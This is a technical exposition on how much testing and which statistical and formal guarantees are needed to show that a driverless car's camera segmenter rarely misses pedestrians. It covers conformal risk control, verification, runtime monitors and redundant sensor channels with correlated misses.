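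Even with sensible categories, the estimate does not measure harm. Suppose three million encounters include 300 kinds that occur once, so the estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is 10⁻⁴. If the segmenter misses everyone in new kinds of encounters, those misses alone raise its miss rate to 100 times the limit. If it misses only one in 10,000 of these people, the misses add 10⁻⁸. Good–Turing counts a pedestrian with an unusual umbrella and a person lying in the road as equally new, although the segmenter may find one easily and overlook the other. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each kind by its risk, but someone has to choose the weights, and nobody knows the right weight for a kind that has never occurred.

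### Rare conditions that add up

Another approach estimates how common an unseen condition could still be. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many recorded scenarios a dataset needs so that every category above a chosen frequency has probably appeared. A single category that makes up one scenario in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 30,000 independent scenarios. The dataset may still lack many rarer categories, which together can matter more than any common one.

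Suppose there are 10,000 rare conditions in which the segmenter always misses the pedestrian, and each occurs in one encounter in a billion. Together they produce a miss rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times the limit. A test of 3.0 million encounters would contain about 30 misses, nearly all with different causes. If developers repaired the causes of all 30 without introducing new errors, the miss rate would fall by only 0.3%. To reach 10⁻⁶, they would have to find and repair 9,000 conditions, which would take about 2.3 billion encounters. If a single condition had caused all 30 misses, one successful repair would have been enough to meet the limit.

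*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that, under SOTIF, if many rare triggering conditions together carry much of the risk, finding enough of them before release may cost too much, even when all the evidence about known hazards favours release. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that the remaining risk is unknown even after a test has covered 100% of the scenarios a criterion requires. The number of different causes behind the misses is therefore worth reporting along with the miss rate, because 30 misses with 30 different causes suggest that many more causes remain, whereas a single shared cause suggests a problem that developers can fix.

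### Objects outside the training classes

A segmenter has to assign every pixel to one of its classes, even if the object belongs to none of them. If a sofa has fallen off a truck, the planner will probably brake if the segmenter labels it "car", but not if it labels it "road". A high score for "road" doesn't show that the label is right, because softmax only compares the known classes with each other. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that these scores therefore can't serve as probabilities of being correct in an open world. It also gives a milder example, in which detectors trained before electric scooters appeared would generally have classified their riders as pedestrians. The planner may then misjudge how fast the riders move, but it still has the information that a person is there.

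Some methods score each pixel by how little it resembles the known classes. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark for these methods, has one track with large, conspicuous objects and one with small hazards on the road. The usual error measure is the share of ordinary pixels that trigger an alarm when the threshold is set to detect 95% of the pixels on unknown objects.

| Work | Test | False alarms among ordinary pixels |
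|---|---|---|
| *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) | SegmentMeIfYouCan, conspicuous objects | 2.9% |
| *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) | Fishyscapes Static, objects pasted into street scenes | 2.3% |

The first method doesn't require retraining the segmenter. It clearly outperformed Maskomaly, an earlier method, on small road hazards, but a competitor trained on extra images of unfamiliar objects did best.

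These error rates are high for a car. In an image of 2048 by 1024 pixels, 2.9% is about 60,000 pixels, the area that 37 pedestrians cover at a distance of 50 metres. The rates are also measured with the method set to miss 5% of the pixels on unknown objects, which could be the edges of large objects or the whole of small ones. Researchers chose the objects for these benchmarks, so the results don't show how often such objects lie on real roads. Without that frequency, engineers can't include unknown objects in the weighted sum, however well a method performs on them.

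### Published lists of safety concerns

Willers and colleagues listed nine safety concerns about neural networks in driving, meaning sources of functional insufficiencies, such as a training set that lacks a particular road sign. Abrecht and colleagues, also at Bosch, expanded the list to fourteen. They kept six, divided or broadened the other three into six, and added two. The concerns relate to a miss rate per encounter in different ways.

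| Source | Concern | Relation to a measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Nobody can fully specify the ODD | Testers may omit a condition without knowing it |
| | Data cover too little of the ODD | The rate is weak evidence for the missing part |
| | The world changes over time | The rate becomes outdated |
| Data | Test data leak into development | The measured rate is too low |
| | Labels are poor | People missing from the labels can hide misses |
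| | Data are biased | Separate rates for each group can reveal the effect |
| | Recordings differ from operation, e.g. in camera type | The rate may not apply to the car |
| Network | Training choices have side effects | The rate rises if they cause misses in tested conditions |
| | Confidence scores are unreliable | No effect on the rate unless the labels change |
| | Small image changes alter the output | The rate includes natural changes that occur in the test |
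| | Nobody understands the network's decisions | The rate gives no causes |
| Evaluation | Intention, specification and result differ | The rate helps only if the definition of a miss fits the intention |
| | Scores ignore safety | Counting encounters avoids much of this problem |
| | Behaviour in rare cases is unknown | The test needs enough rare cases |

Only a few of these concerns would show up as a higher miss rate. Most of the others affect whether the measured rate is correct or whether it applies to the car on the road, so a manufacturer needs other evidence to address them. For example, it can show that nobody used the test recordings in training, or that the test cars had the same cameras as the cars on sale.

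In April 2026, Pavlitska and colleagues assessed the risks of five limitations of perception networks, using the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 and the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the automotive cybersecurity standard. In the threat analysis, they rated poor generalisation to new situations and poor robustness to altered inputs as high risks. They rated lack of explainability and implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, as medium risks, and slow processing as a medium or low risk. They based these ratings on their own judgement, not on accident data.

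A miss rate can account for slow processing if engineers run the test on the car's own computer and count labels that arrive too late as misses. The same network might never be late on a faster laboratory computer. Implausible outputs mostly cause needless braking, so they belong in the false-alarm rate.

A miss rate cannot account for deliberate attacks. Pavlitska and colleagues consider, among other threats, a sticker that makes the network classify a vehicle as empty road. To include this threat in the weighted sum, engineers would need the share of encounters that involve such stickers, but an attacker decides where and when to place them. Even if no recording contains one, a single sticker on a vehicle parked at a busy junction could affect every car that passes.

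## Statistical and formal guarantees for the network's output

Testing three million encounters in every condition is expensive, so a method that guaranteed a low miss rate with less data would be valuable. Several methods provide guarantees about a segmenter's output, but each guarantees a specific claim that is often weaker than "the network rarely misses people".

### Conformal risk control

The usual rule labels a pixel "person" only if no other class has a higher score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace it with an adjustable threshold and use labelled images to set it. Engineers supply a trained network, n labelled images that played no part in its training (the calibration images), a tolerated error α and a loss. The loss is a number between 0 and 1 that rates the error on one image, here the share of its person pixels that the network misses.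 The procedure has three steps:

1. For a setting λ between 0 and 1, label a pixel "person" if its score for that class is at least 1 − λ.
2. Calculate the average loss R̂(λ) over the calibration images.
3. Choose the smallest λ for which

(n/(n+1)) · R̂(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

A larger λ lowers the threshold, so a pixel on a coat that scores 0.40 for "person" and 0.45 for "road" becomes "person" once λ reaches 0.60. The left side of the rule is the average loss over the n calibration images and the next, unlabelled image, assuming that image has the worst possible loss of 1. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, the average loss on the calibration images can be at most 0.0991.

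The method requires that the loss never rises as λ grows, which is true here because labelling more pixels "person" can't make the network miss more person pixels. The calibration images and the next image must also be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Images drawn independently from the same roads satisfy this. Engineers may then claim that the share of person pixels missed is at most α, averaged over random choices of the calibration images and the next image.

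Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, with 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share of missed polyp pixels averaged 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The share therefore probably exceeded 0.1 in nearly half of the splits. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits only the average over splits.

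For the illustrative car's limit of 10⁻⁶, the term 1/(n+1) alone requires at least 999,999 calibration examples, even if the network makes no errors on them. With fewer, no λ satisfies the rule, and the method falls back on the most cautious setting, λ = 1, which labels every pixel "person". This setting preserves the guarantee but prevents the car from moving.

The guarantee needs only a million examples, a third as many as the zero-failure test needs at 95% confidence, because it is weaker. A setting with a true miss rate of two in a million has a 14% chance of producing no misses in a million examples. The guarantee allows such cases as long as the average miss rate over all possible calibration sets stays within the bound, but a manufacturer has only one calibration set.

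### Averages, pixels and individual pedestrians

A guarantee about pixels can hold even when the network misses whole people, because people close to the camera account for most of the pixels labelled as people. If every image contains one person 10 metres away and another 50 metres away, a network that never finds the distant one can have a loss of 3.9%, which satisfies α = 5%.

Engineers can make the guarantee limit the expected miss rate per encounter by calibrating on recorded encounters and setting the loss to 1 for a missed encounter and 0 otherwise. The 999,999 examples must then be independent encounters, not frames.

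Even so, the guarantee holds on average over pedestrians, not for each one. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) notes that the risk can vary substantially between images even when the average is controlled. Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026), in *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, measured such differences on Cityscapes. They used 400 calibration images, α = 10% and a loss that covers all classes, and sorted the images into three groups by how much road they show. Images with little road tend to contain more objects.

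| Method | Average loss | Average loss in the worst group | Labelled area relative to true area |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 9.6% | 18.7% | 2.9 times |
| One threshold per group | 8.9% | 10.2% | 50.8 times |
| One threshold, with extra weight on rare groups | 4.3% | 10.1% | 6.8 times |

With a single threshold, the average loss meets the target, but the worst group has almost twice the permitted loss. Separate thresholds fix this, but the labelled areas become too large to be useful. Some groups have few calibration images, and with fewer than nine, the term 1/(n+1) alone exceeds 10%. The third method, proposed by Combes and colleagues, is a compromise that guarantees a weighted average of the groups, not each group.

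*Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary* (2026) found a similar gap in segmenters that accept class names as text. Its calibration method met a 10% target for average risk in every configuration on a large collection of everyday scenes, but the risk was between 13.8% and 17.4% when every class counted equally. A rare class such as "wheelchair user" could therefore exceed the target without affecting the average much.

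### The price in false alarms

Mossina, Dalmau and Andéol (2024), in *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation*, extended the method to many classes by letting a pixel carry several labels. The loss is the share of pixels whose correct class is not among their labels. On Cityscapes, a network met a 5% limit on this loss with one label per pixel. A 1% limit required an average of 1.2 labels per pixel, and a 0.5% limit required 2.0. When Mossina and colleagues instead counted an image as a failure if any pixel lacked its correct label, most pixels were given nearly every label.

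If the planner brakes for every pixel labelled both "road" and "person", it will brake needlessly, but if it ignores those pixels, it will miss people that the extra labels caught. Mossina and colleagues leave guarantees specific to pedestrians, and guarantees for video, to future work.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured how many false alarms result from limiting the miss rate of a camera detector that draws boxes around objects. They allowed it to miss an average of 20% of the objects in an image and calibrated it separately for each kind of weather and light. In photographs of fog, rain, snow and sand, it produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. On another dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night scenes brought the rate back to 20% but produced 43 to 117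 false alarms per image, or up to 4.2 million an hour at 10 frames per second.

Taylor and colleagues therefore propose that engineers specify k, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. The detector should then keep every box whose probability of being a real object is at least 1/(1 + k). For k = 99, this threshold is 1%. The rule minimises the expected loss if the probabilities are right, but it does not limit the miss rate. Taylor and colleagues plan to add such a limit.

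### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides a guarantee for the threshold a manufacturer actually installs. Engineers supply independent calibration examples, a list of candidate thresholds drawn up in advance, the limit α and a permitted chance of error δ. For each candidate, the procedure calculates a p-value under the assumption that the true error rate exceeds α. The p-value is small if results as good as those observed would be unlikely under that assumption. Candidates pass if their p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of candidates. Engineers may then choose a passing threshold and state that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data, its true error rate is at most α.

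If the network makes no error on n examples, the p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ, the same expression as in the zero-failure bound. With α = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 5%, the method therefore needs 3.0 million encounters. It lets engineers choose the threshold and demonstrate the limit with the same data, but it does not reduce the amount of testing. If they divided the 5% equally among 20 candidate thresholds, they would need 6.0 million encounters. They can avoid this increase and test each candidate at the full 5% if they start with the most cautious, move to progressively less cautious ones and stop at the first that fails.

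Learn then Test also works for losses that can rise as the threshold falls, and for several error rates at once. Engineers could use it to limit both misses and false alarms, but it returns no threshold if the network isn't good enough to meet both limits. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) limits only false alarms by shrinking the labelled area, which tends to increase misses.

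*Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (Lu, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar failure in networks that outline each object separately. Often no single setting gives good outlines for enough objects, so the method returns several outlines for each object. It guarantees, with a chosen probability, that at least one of them closely matches the true object. The paper applies the method to vehicles, among other things. The method can query every pixel of an image, but the guarantee assumes that each queried pixel lies on a real object, which can't be confirmed in advance in a car.

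Like conformal risk control, Learn then Test gives a guarantee only for encounters that resemble the calibration data. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* used Learn then Test to select the detector thresholds that sometimes failed at far distances and in rain.

### Formal verification

Formal verification needs no sample of encounters. Engineers supply a network, one image and a set of permitted changes to that image, and a program tries to prove that none of the changes alters the output. NNV3, a verification tool that Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present in *NNV3*, describes the set of changed images as

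x = c + Σ aᵢ · vᵢ

where c is the original image, each vᵢ is one direction of change, such as darkening a particular pixel, and linear inequalities limit the numbers aᵢ. The program then calculates, layer by layer, which outputs this set can produce.

Multiplying by the weights is easy to handle, but the many units that replace negative values with zero make the proof difficult. If the input to such a unit can have either sign, an exact calculation has to treat the two cases separately, and 30 of these units can produce about a billion combinations. The program can instead enclose all the cases in one larger set, which is faster. But that set may contain outputs the network never produces, so the proof can fail even though the network is stable. If the proof succeeds, engineers can state that the pixel they checked keeps its label under every permitted change to that particular image.

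Tumlin and colleagues write that exact verification is infeasible for segmentation with many pixels. One of their experiments shows what is feasible for a smaller network, which has five hidden layers and reads handwritten digits. The experiment examined small changes to the weights, which can come from rounding or hardware faults. When the weights of one layer could vary by 0.2% of their range, NNV3 proved that the answer stayed correct for 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method did so for 13. A proof of this kind could support an ISO 26262 argument about small weight errors, but segmenters are much larger than this network.

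Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, replace the proof with random sampling. They apply random changes to an image, run the network on each result and calculate a range for every class score at each pixel. A pixel counts as robust if the range for its original class lies entirely above the ranges for all other classes.

| Images | Network parameters | Share of random changes covered | Average run time |
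|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays, 512 × 512 pixels | 14.8 million | 99.9% | 5.6 minutes |
| Street scenes (CamVid), 720 × 960 | 12.5 million | 99.9% | 18.3 minutes |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes), 1024 × 2048 | 65.9 million | 99% | 3.5 minutes |

The Cityscapes run was shorter because it used a simpler method and 921 samples instead of 8,000. All three results have a confidence of 99.7%. For CamVid, engineers can say: "With 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of changes drawn at random from the stated distribution leave the labels of the robust pixels in this image unchanged." This guarantee doesn't cover an attacker, who would look for changes in the remaining 0.1%.

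In all this work, "robust" means that a pixel's label stays the same when the image is changed, not that the label is correct. If the segmenter labels a pedestrian "road" in the original image and in every changed version, the pedestrian's pixels count as robust. A segmenter that labelled every pixel of every image "road" would be perfectly robust.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size because it only requires running them. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) adapts it to segmentation. Engineers choose a noise level σ and a required majority τ of at least one half. The method adds random noise to the image many times, segments each noisy copy and counts the labels at every pixel. If a statistical test shows that one label appears with a probability above τ, the pixel gets that label; otherwise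 it gets none. The method also corrects for running a separate test on each of the two million pixels.

The labels are then stable against any change to the image of size up to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.17. In the experiments, engineers could assert: "With a probability of at least 99.9%, every pixel that received a label keeps it under any change of size up to R." This applies to the smoothed segmenter, which takes the majority over noisy copies, and not to the original network.

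Fischer and colleagues tested 100 Cityscapes images on a single graphics card.

| Version | R | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Pixels without a label | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 97% | 81% | 0% | 0.5 s |
| Smoothed | 0.17 | 88% | 59% | 11% | 93 s |
| Smoothed, several image scales | 0.17 | 88% | 57% | 9% | 1,041 s |
| Smoothed, quarter scale, more samples | 0.82 | 77% | 38% | 20% | 230 s |

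A newer graphics card would shorten these times, but the second row still requires 110 runs of the network per image, or 1,100 runs per second at 10 frames per second. The pixels without a label lie mostly where classes meet. A distant pedestrian consists largely of such borders, so most of the pedestrian's pixels may be unlabelled. Engineers would also have to decide whether the car should brake for unlabelled pixels.

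The guarantee covers only changes much smaller than those that occur on the road. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, darkening a whole Cityscapes image by one of 255 brightness levels is a change of size 9.8, nearly 60 times the R in the second row. Dusk or low sun changes an image far more. The guarantee is useful against an attacker who can alter pixel values slightly, but it can't replace test encounters, because an image of another pedestrian on another street will never be that close to a tested image.

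### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a program that checks the segmenter while the car is driving. It gives each image or region a score for how uncertain or unfamiliar it is and raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold. The car can then slow down or stop. If p is the network's miss rate per encounter and u is the share of those misses that the monitor fails to flag, then

remaining miss rate = p · u

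This assumes that the flag comes early enough for the car to stop and that the car responds safely. A flag that comes too late counts toward u.

With a monitor, the network no longer has to meet the limit of 10⁻⁶ by itself. If the network misses one encounter in 10,000, the monitor can overlook up to one in 100 of those misses and the limit is still met. But the manufacturer also has to demonstrate the share that the monitor overlooks, and that requires testing it on a sample of the network's misses. The table applies the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence and treats p as known.

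| Network's miss rate p | Permitted u | Misses that the monitor must flag without exception | Encounters needed to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.1% | 2,995 | 3.0 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 299 | 3.0 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10% | 29 | 2.9 million |

The last column hardly changes because demonstrating u takes about 3/u misses, and collecting that many misses takes about 3/(p · u) encounters. A monitor therefore loosens the requirement on the network but does not reduce the amount of random testing.

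Engineers could collect misses faster by staging difficult scenes, but u, the share of misses that the monitor fails to flag, depends on the kind of miss. Suppose 90% of misses on the road happen in visibly poor conditions, where the monitor flags all of them, and 10% happen in ordinary-looking scenes, where it flags none. A test in staged fog would give u = 0, but the true value is 10%. If the network misses one encounter in 10,000, the rate of unflagged misses would be 10⁻⁵ per encounter, ten times the limit of 10⁻⁶.

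Misses in ordinary-looking scenes are especially hard to flag if the monitor relies on the network's own scores. Mossina and colleagues note that the highest softmax score is often close to 1 even for ambiguous inputs. If the network gives a pedestrian's pixels a score of 0.99 for "road", such a monitor cannot distinguish those pixels from real road. An independent sensor might still detect the pedestrian.

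The response to an uncertainty flag also affects which errors a monitor can reduce. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* rejects uncertain detections, which can reduce only false alarms. To catch missed pedestrians, a monitor has to treat uncertain "road" labels as possibly wrong.

False alarms limit how low engineers can set the monitor's threshold. A monitor that flags every frame has u = 0, but the car would never drive. At 10 frames per second, a monitor that wrongly flags one frame in 10,000 raises 3.6 false alarms an hour, or one every 14 kilometres at 50 km/h. If the car braked hard each time, it would brake needlessly far more often than the once in 8 million kilometres allowed in the worked example for Annex C of the SOTIF standard. A gentler response causes fewer rear-end collisions but may not stop the car in time for a pedestrian.

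In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off for three monitors on four networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. They set each monitor to flag 95% of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images were everyday photographs of other things, the monitors also flagged 46% to 72% of familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were random noise, one monitor wrongly flagged 0.5% of familiar images on one network and 99.8% on another. The recent methods for finding unknown objects on roads raise far fewer false alarms at the same setting. But a monitor that flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs may not flag 95% of misses, because a network can miss a pedestrian in a familiar scene.

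Engineers can calibrate a monitor directly on errors. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) limits the share of wrongly segmented pixels that get no warning, separately near the predicted outline and away from it. In medicine, a person reviews the flagged areas before anyone acts on them, whereas a car has to respond within a second or two. Applying the same rule to missed encounters with a 1% limit on u would require at least 99 recorded misses, and the limit would again hold only on average.

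These misses must come from the same network that runs in the car. Henriksson and colleagues saved each network at regular intervals during training and found that the monitors' performance changed as the network's performance changed. Engineers therefore have to measure both u and p again after retraining a segmenter.

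## Adding a second sensor or a second network

A runtime monitor can only warn that the segmenter may be wrong, whereas a second channel, such as a lidar with its own detection network, looks for pedestrians directly. The car can brake if either channel reports one. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for this design. If a car merges camera, radar and lidar data into a single channel, the sensors overlap but do not work independently, and mud on the camera lens can affect the combined result. With separate channels, the car can keep driving safely on one while the other is unavailable.

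### Why two channels seem to need so little testing

Suppose the camera channel misses a share p₁ of encounters and the lidar channel a share p₂. If their misses are independent, both miss the same encounter with probability

P(both miss) = p₁ · p₂

If two channels each miss one encounter in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same encounter one time in a million, the rate permitted for the illustrative car. By the zero-failure bound, showing with 95% confidence that a channel meets its rate takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, compared with 3.0 million to show the one-in-a-million rate directly. For 95% confidence in both channels' results together, each channel needs about 3,700 encounters, and both can be tested on the same recordings.

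Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, use this reasoning in an example. They describe the safety framework behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In the example, a car has three sensors and brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero times, once and twice. Allowing for the small sample, the team estimates their miss probabilities as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The probability that at least two miss is then

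p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing only the complete system would require about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for this first analysis and warn that their examples give up some realism for clarity.

### What a shared cause does to the joint miss rate

Suppose 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that makes both channels miss, such as a pedestrian hidden by a van until the last moment. If each channel misses one in 1,000 encounters, shared causes produce joint misses in 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Unrelated misses coincide in about another 10⁻⁶, so the joint rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the limit.

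Gottschalk and colleagues express the same effect through the correlation ρ between the channels' misses. If both channels have miss rate p, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

The table applies this formula to the illustrative car.

| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate if each channel misses 1 in 1,000 | Miss rate each channel would need | Encounters to test each channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
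| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 million |

Gottschalk and colleagues in Wuppertal found the same pattern when they estimated how many frames are needed to show fewer deaths than with human drivers. In their best case, one channel needs 1.5 trillion frames, two independent channels need 52 million, and three need 1.5 million. If the channels' errors have a correlation of 0.01, two channels still need 37 billion. The team says correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature.

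Channels' misses can be correlated even if the channels share no defect. Suppose 5% of encounters happen at night, each channel misses 2% of those, and neither misses anyone by day. Each channel then misses one encounter in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses at night are independent, both miss the same 0.04% of night encounters, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ of all encounters. This is 20 times the limit, because the same encounters are hard for both.

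The arithmetic for measuring the dependence is the same as for a runtime monitor. If the first channel misses one encounter in 1,000, the second must miss at most one in 1,000 of those cases. Showing this takes about 3,000 cases in which the first channel missed someone and the second did not, and collecting them takes about three million encounters. Gottschalk and colleagues also conclude, from the statistics of correlation coefficients, that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

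If neither channel misses anyone in the short test of 3,000 encounters, the test gives no information about whether they would miss the same people. Comparing the two channels on unlabelled recordings reveals cases where only one missed the pedestrian, but not cases where both did, because their outputs then agree. The shorter test therefore relies on an assumption about how often both channels miss the same person, and checking that assumption would require the test data that the shorter test saves.

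### Splitting an ASIL between two channels

ISO 26262 gives credit for redundancy. If two elements must both fail before a hazard arises, engineers may split the safety requirement between them and develop each to a lower ASIL. *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes* (Parker, Godof and colleagues, 2018) counts QM as 0, ASIL A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and the parts of a split must add up to at least the value of the original ASIL. The driverless car's ASIL D requirement to report people could become two ASIL B requirements, one for the camera channel and one for the lidar, or an ASIL C and an ASIL A requirement.

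*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that both requirements keep the original ASIL unless the two elements are sufficiently independent. *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, from the safety consultancy exida, gives the definitions from the 2011 edition. Failures are dependent if the probability that they occur together is not the product of their separate probabilities. In a common-cause failure, one event makes several elements fail, as when a voltage spike shuts down both computers. In a cascading failure, one element's failure makes another fail, as when a faulty camera computer floods a shared data line and delays the lidar's messages. Two elements are independent if no failure of either kind leads to a violation of a safety goal.

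When two networks miss the same pedestrian, this may not count as a dependent failure under ISO 26262. The standard defines a failure as the result of a fault, meaning an abnormal condition, and a network that overlooks someone in a dark coat may be working as built. ISO also excludes nominal performance from the scope of Part 9 (2018), which contains the rules for splitting an ASIL and for analysing dependent failures. Engineers can therefore show that two channels have separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring without knowing how often both miss the same person.

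Adding the ASILs of two channels doesn't give their joint miss rate either, because an ASIL sets how rigorously a channel must be developed, not how often it may miss. Two ASIL B channels can therefore satisfy an ASIL D requirement on paper without any limit on their joint miss rate. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* proposes extending the analysis of dependent failures to the technological shortcomings that SOTIF covers.

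### How often two channels miss the same object

Using different types of sensor avoids some common causes of failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of direct sunlight, which can blind a camera while a radar continues to measure distances. Other faults affect the combined result regardless of the type of sensor. Software can freeze or delay images before the car combines them with other data, and a calibration error can shift the positions of objects while every sensor still appears to work normally.

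*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) reports which objects a camera detector and a lidar detector each found in real street scenes, using 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes. The last two columns below follow from its figures.

| Objects | Missed by camera | Missed by lidar | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
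| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |
| Cars | 42.6% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 12.1% | 0.49 |
| All, within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| All, 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |

Distance explains part of the correlation, because distant objects are hard for both sensors. But the correlation remains among objects within 10 metres, where the lidar missed 16% of all objects and 28% of those the camera missed.

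These miss rates are per object, so they are far higher than a miss rate per encounter would be, and a detection in the wrong place also counts as a miss. Nobody can infer from them how strongly two channels would be correlated if each missed only one encounter in 1,000. They do show that a second sensor is useful, since it finds more than a third of the pedestrians the camera misses. They also show that using sensors that work on different physical principles does not by itself make their misses independent.

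Two networks that use the same camera have more in common than two that use different sensors. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects, and varied what each pair shared.

| What differed between the two networks | Correlation of errors, letters | Correlation of errors, objects |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random course of training | 0.71 | 0.73 |
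| Network design | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training images | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Training images, design and starting method | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation slightly, while using a different design barely changed it. The correlation was weakest, about 0.25, on images where the networks were least certain, and close to 1 where they were most certain, though they probably made few errors on those images. If this also holds for segmentation networks, a second network helps least when the first confidently labels a pedestrian "road". A monitor based on the first network's scores also fails in that case.

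The team also tried to train networks to make different errors. A mild penalty for shared errors lowered the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and made the pair almost one percentage point more accurate. A severe penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit from five angles. The average correlation between the networks' errors fell to 0.24, but all five were still wrong at once on about 3% of digits, compared with about 0.09% if their errors had been independent. They conclude that, with the correlations they measured, using several networks would reduce the required test data by a factor of ten at most. These experiments used simple classification tasks, so it remains unclear whether training for independence would help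 with real sensors and segmentation.

Separate training sets also need to be labeled independently. If the same annotators label both sets under the same instructions, they may leave out barely visible pedestrians in both, and both networks then learn to treat such pedestrians as background. If those annotators also label the test set, the measured miss rate will leave out these shared misses because the pedestrians are missing from the test labels too.

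A network that takes both camera and lidar data is still a single channel. It may perform better than a network with one sensor, but Gottschalk and colleagues note that engineers can only test it directly, as a whole.

### A railway calculation with six channels

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) use the argument from redundancy to calculate an hourly hazard rate. They consider unstaffed freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h and detect obstacles only with cameras. The hazard is a report of "no obstacle" when there is one. It may occur at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the limit for SIL 3, the second-highest railway integrity level. They justify this limit on the grounds that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

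Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring. One channel uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train carries three of these modules, each with different training and software, and brakes as soon as the modules disagree.

The safety assessment starts with a fault tree, which traces the hazard to two main causes. In the first, the channels disagree, but a fault in the voter, which compares them, hides the disagreement. In the second, both channels fail together. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that development to the highest railway integrity level has removed all systematic faults from the hardware and conventional software. This leaves random hardware faults and the channels' failures to recognise obstacles.

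For the network, they propose a statistical test in four steps:

1. Calculate groups of images that the network treats as equivalent, so that one obstacle image in a group can change gradually into another without changing the result.
2. Draw obstacle images at random from a large database until every group has appeared, and repeat this many times. With 100 equally common groups, one such run takes about 519 images on average.
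3. If a substantial number of images fit no group, retrain the network on more images and start again.
4. Otherwise, suppose that an undiscovered group of missed obstacles exists with a certain frequency, and continue drawing until such a group would very probably have appeared.

The fourth step has the same limit as any random test. To have a 95% chance of finding a group that makes up one obstacle in a million, it needs about three million independent images. The database must also contain obstacles in the same proportions as on real tracks.

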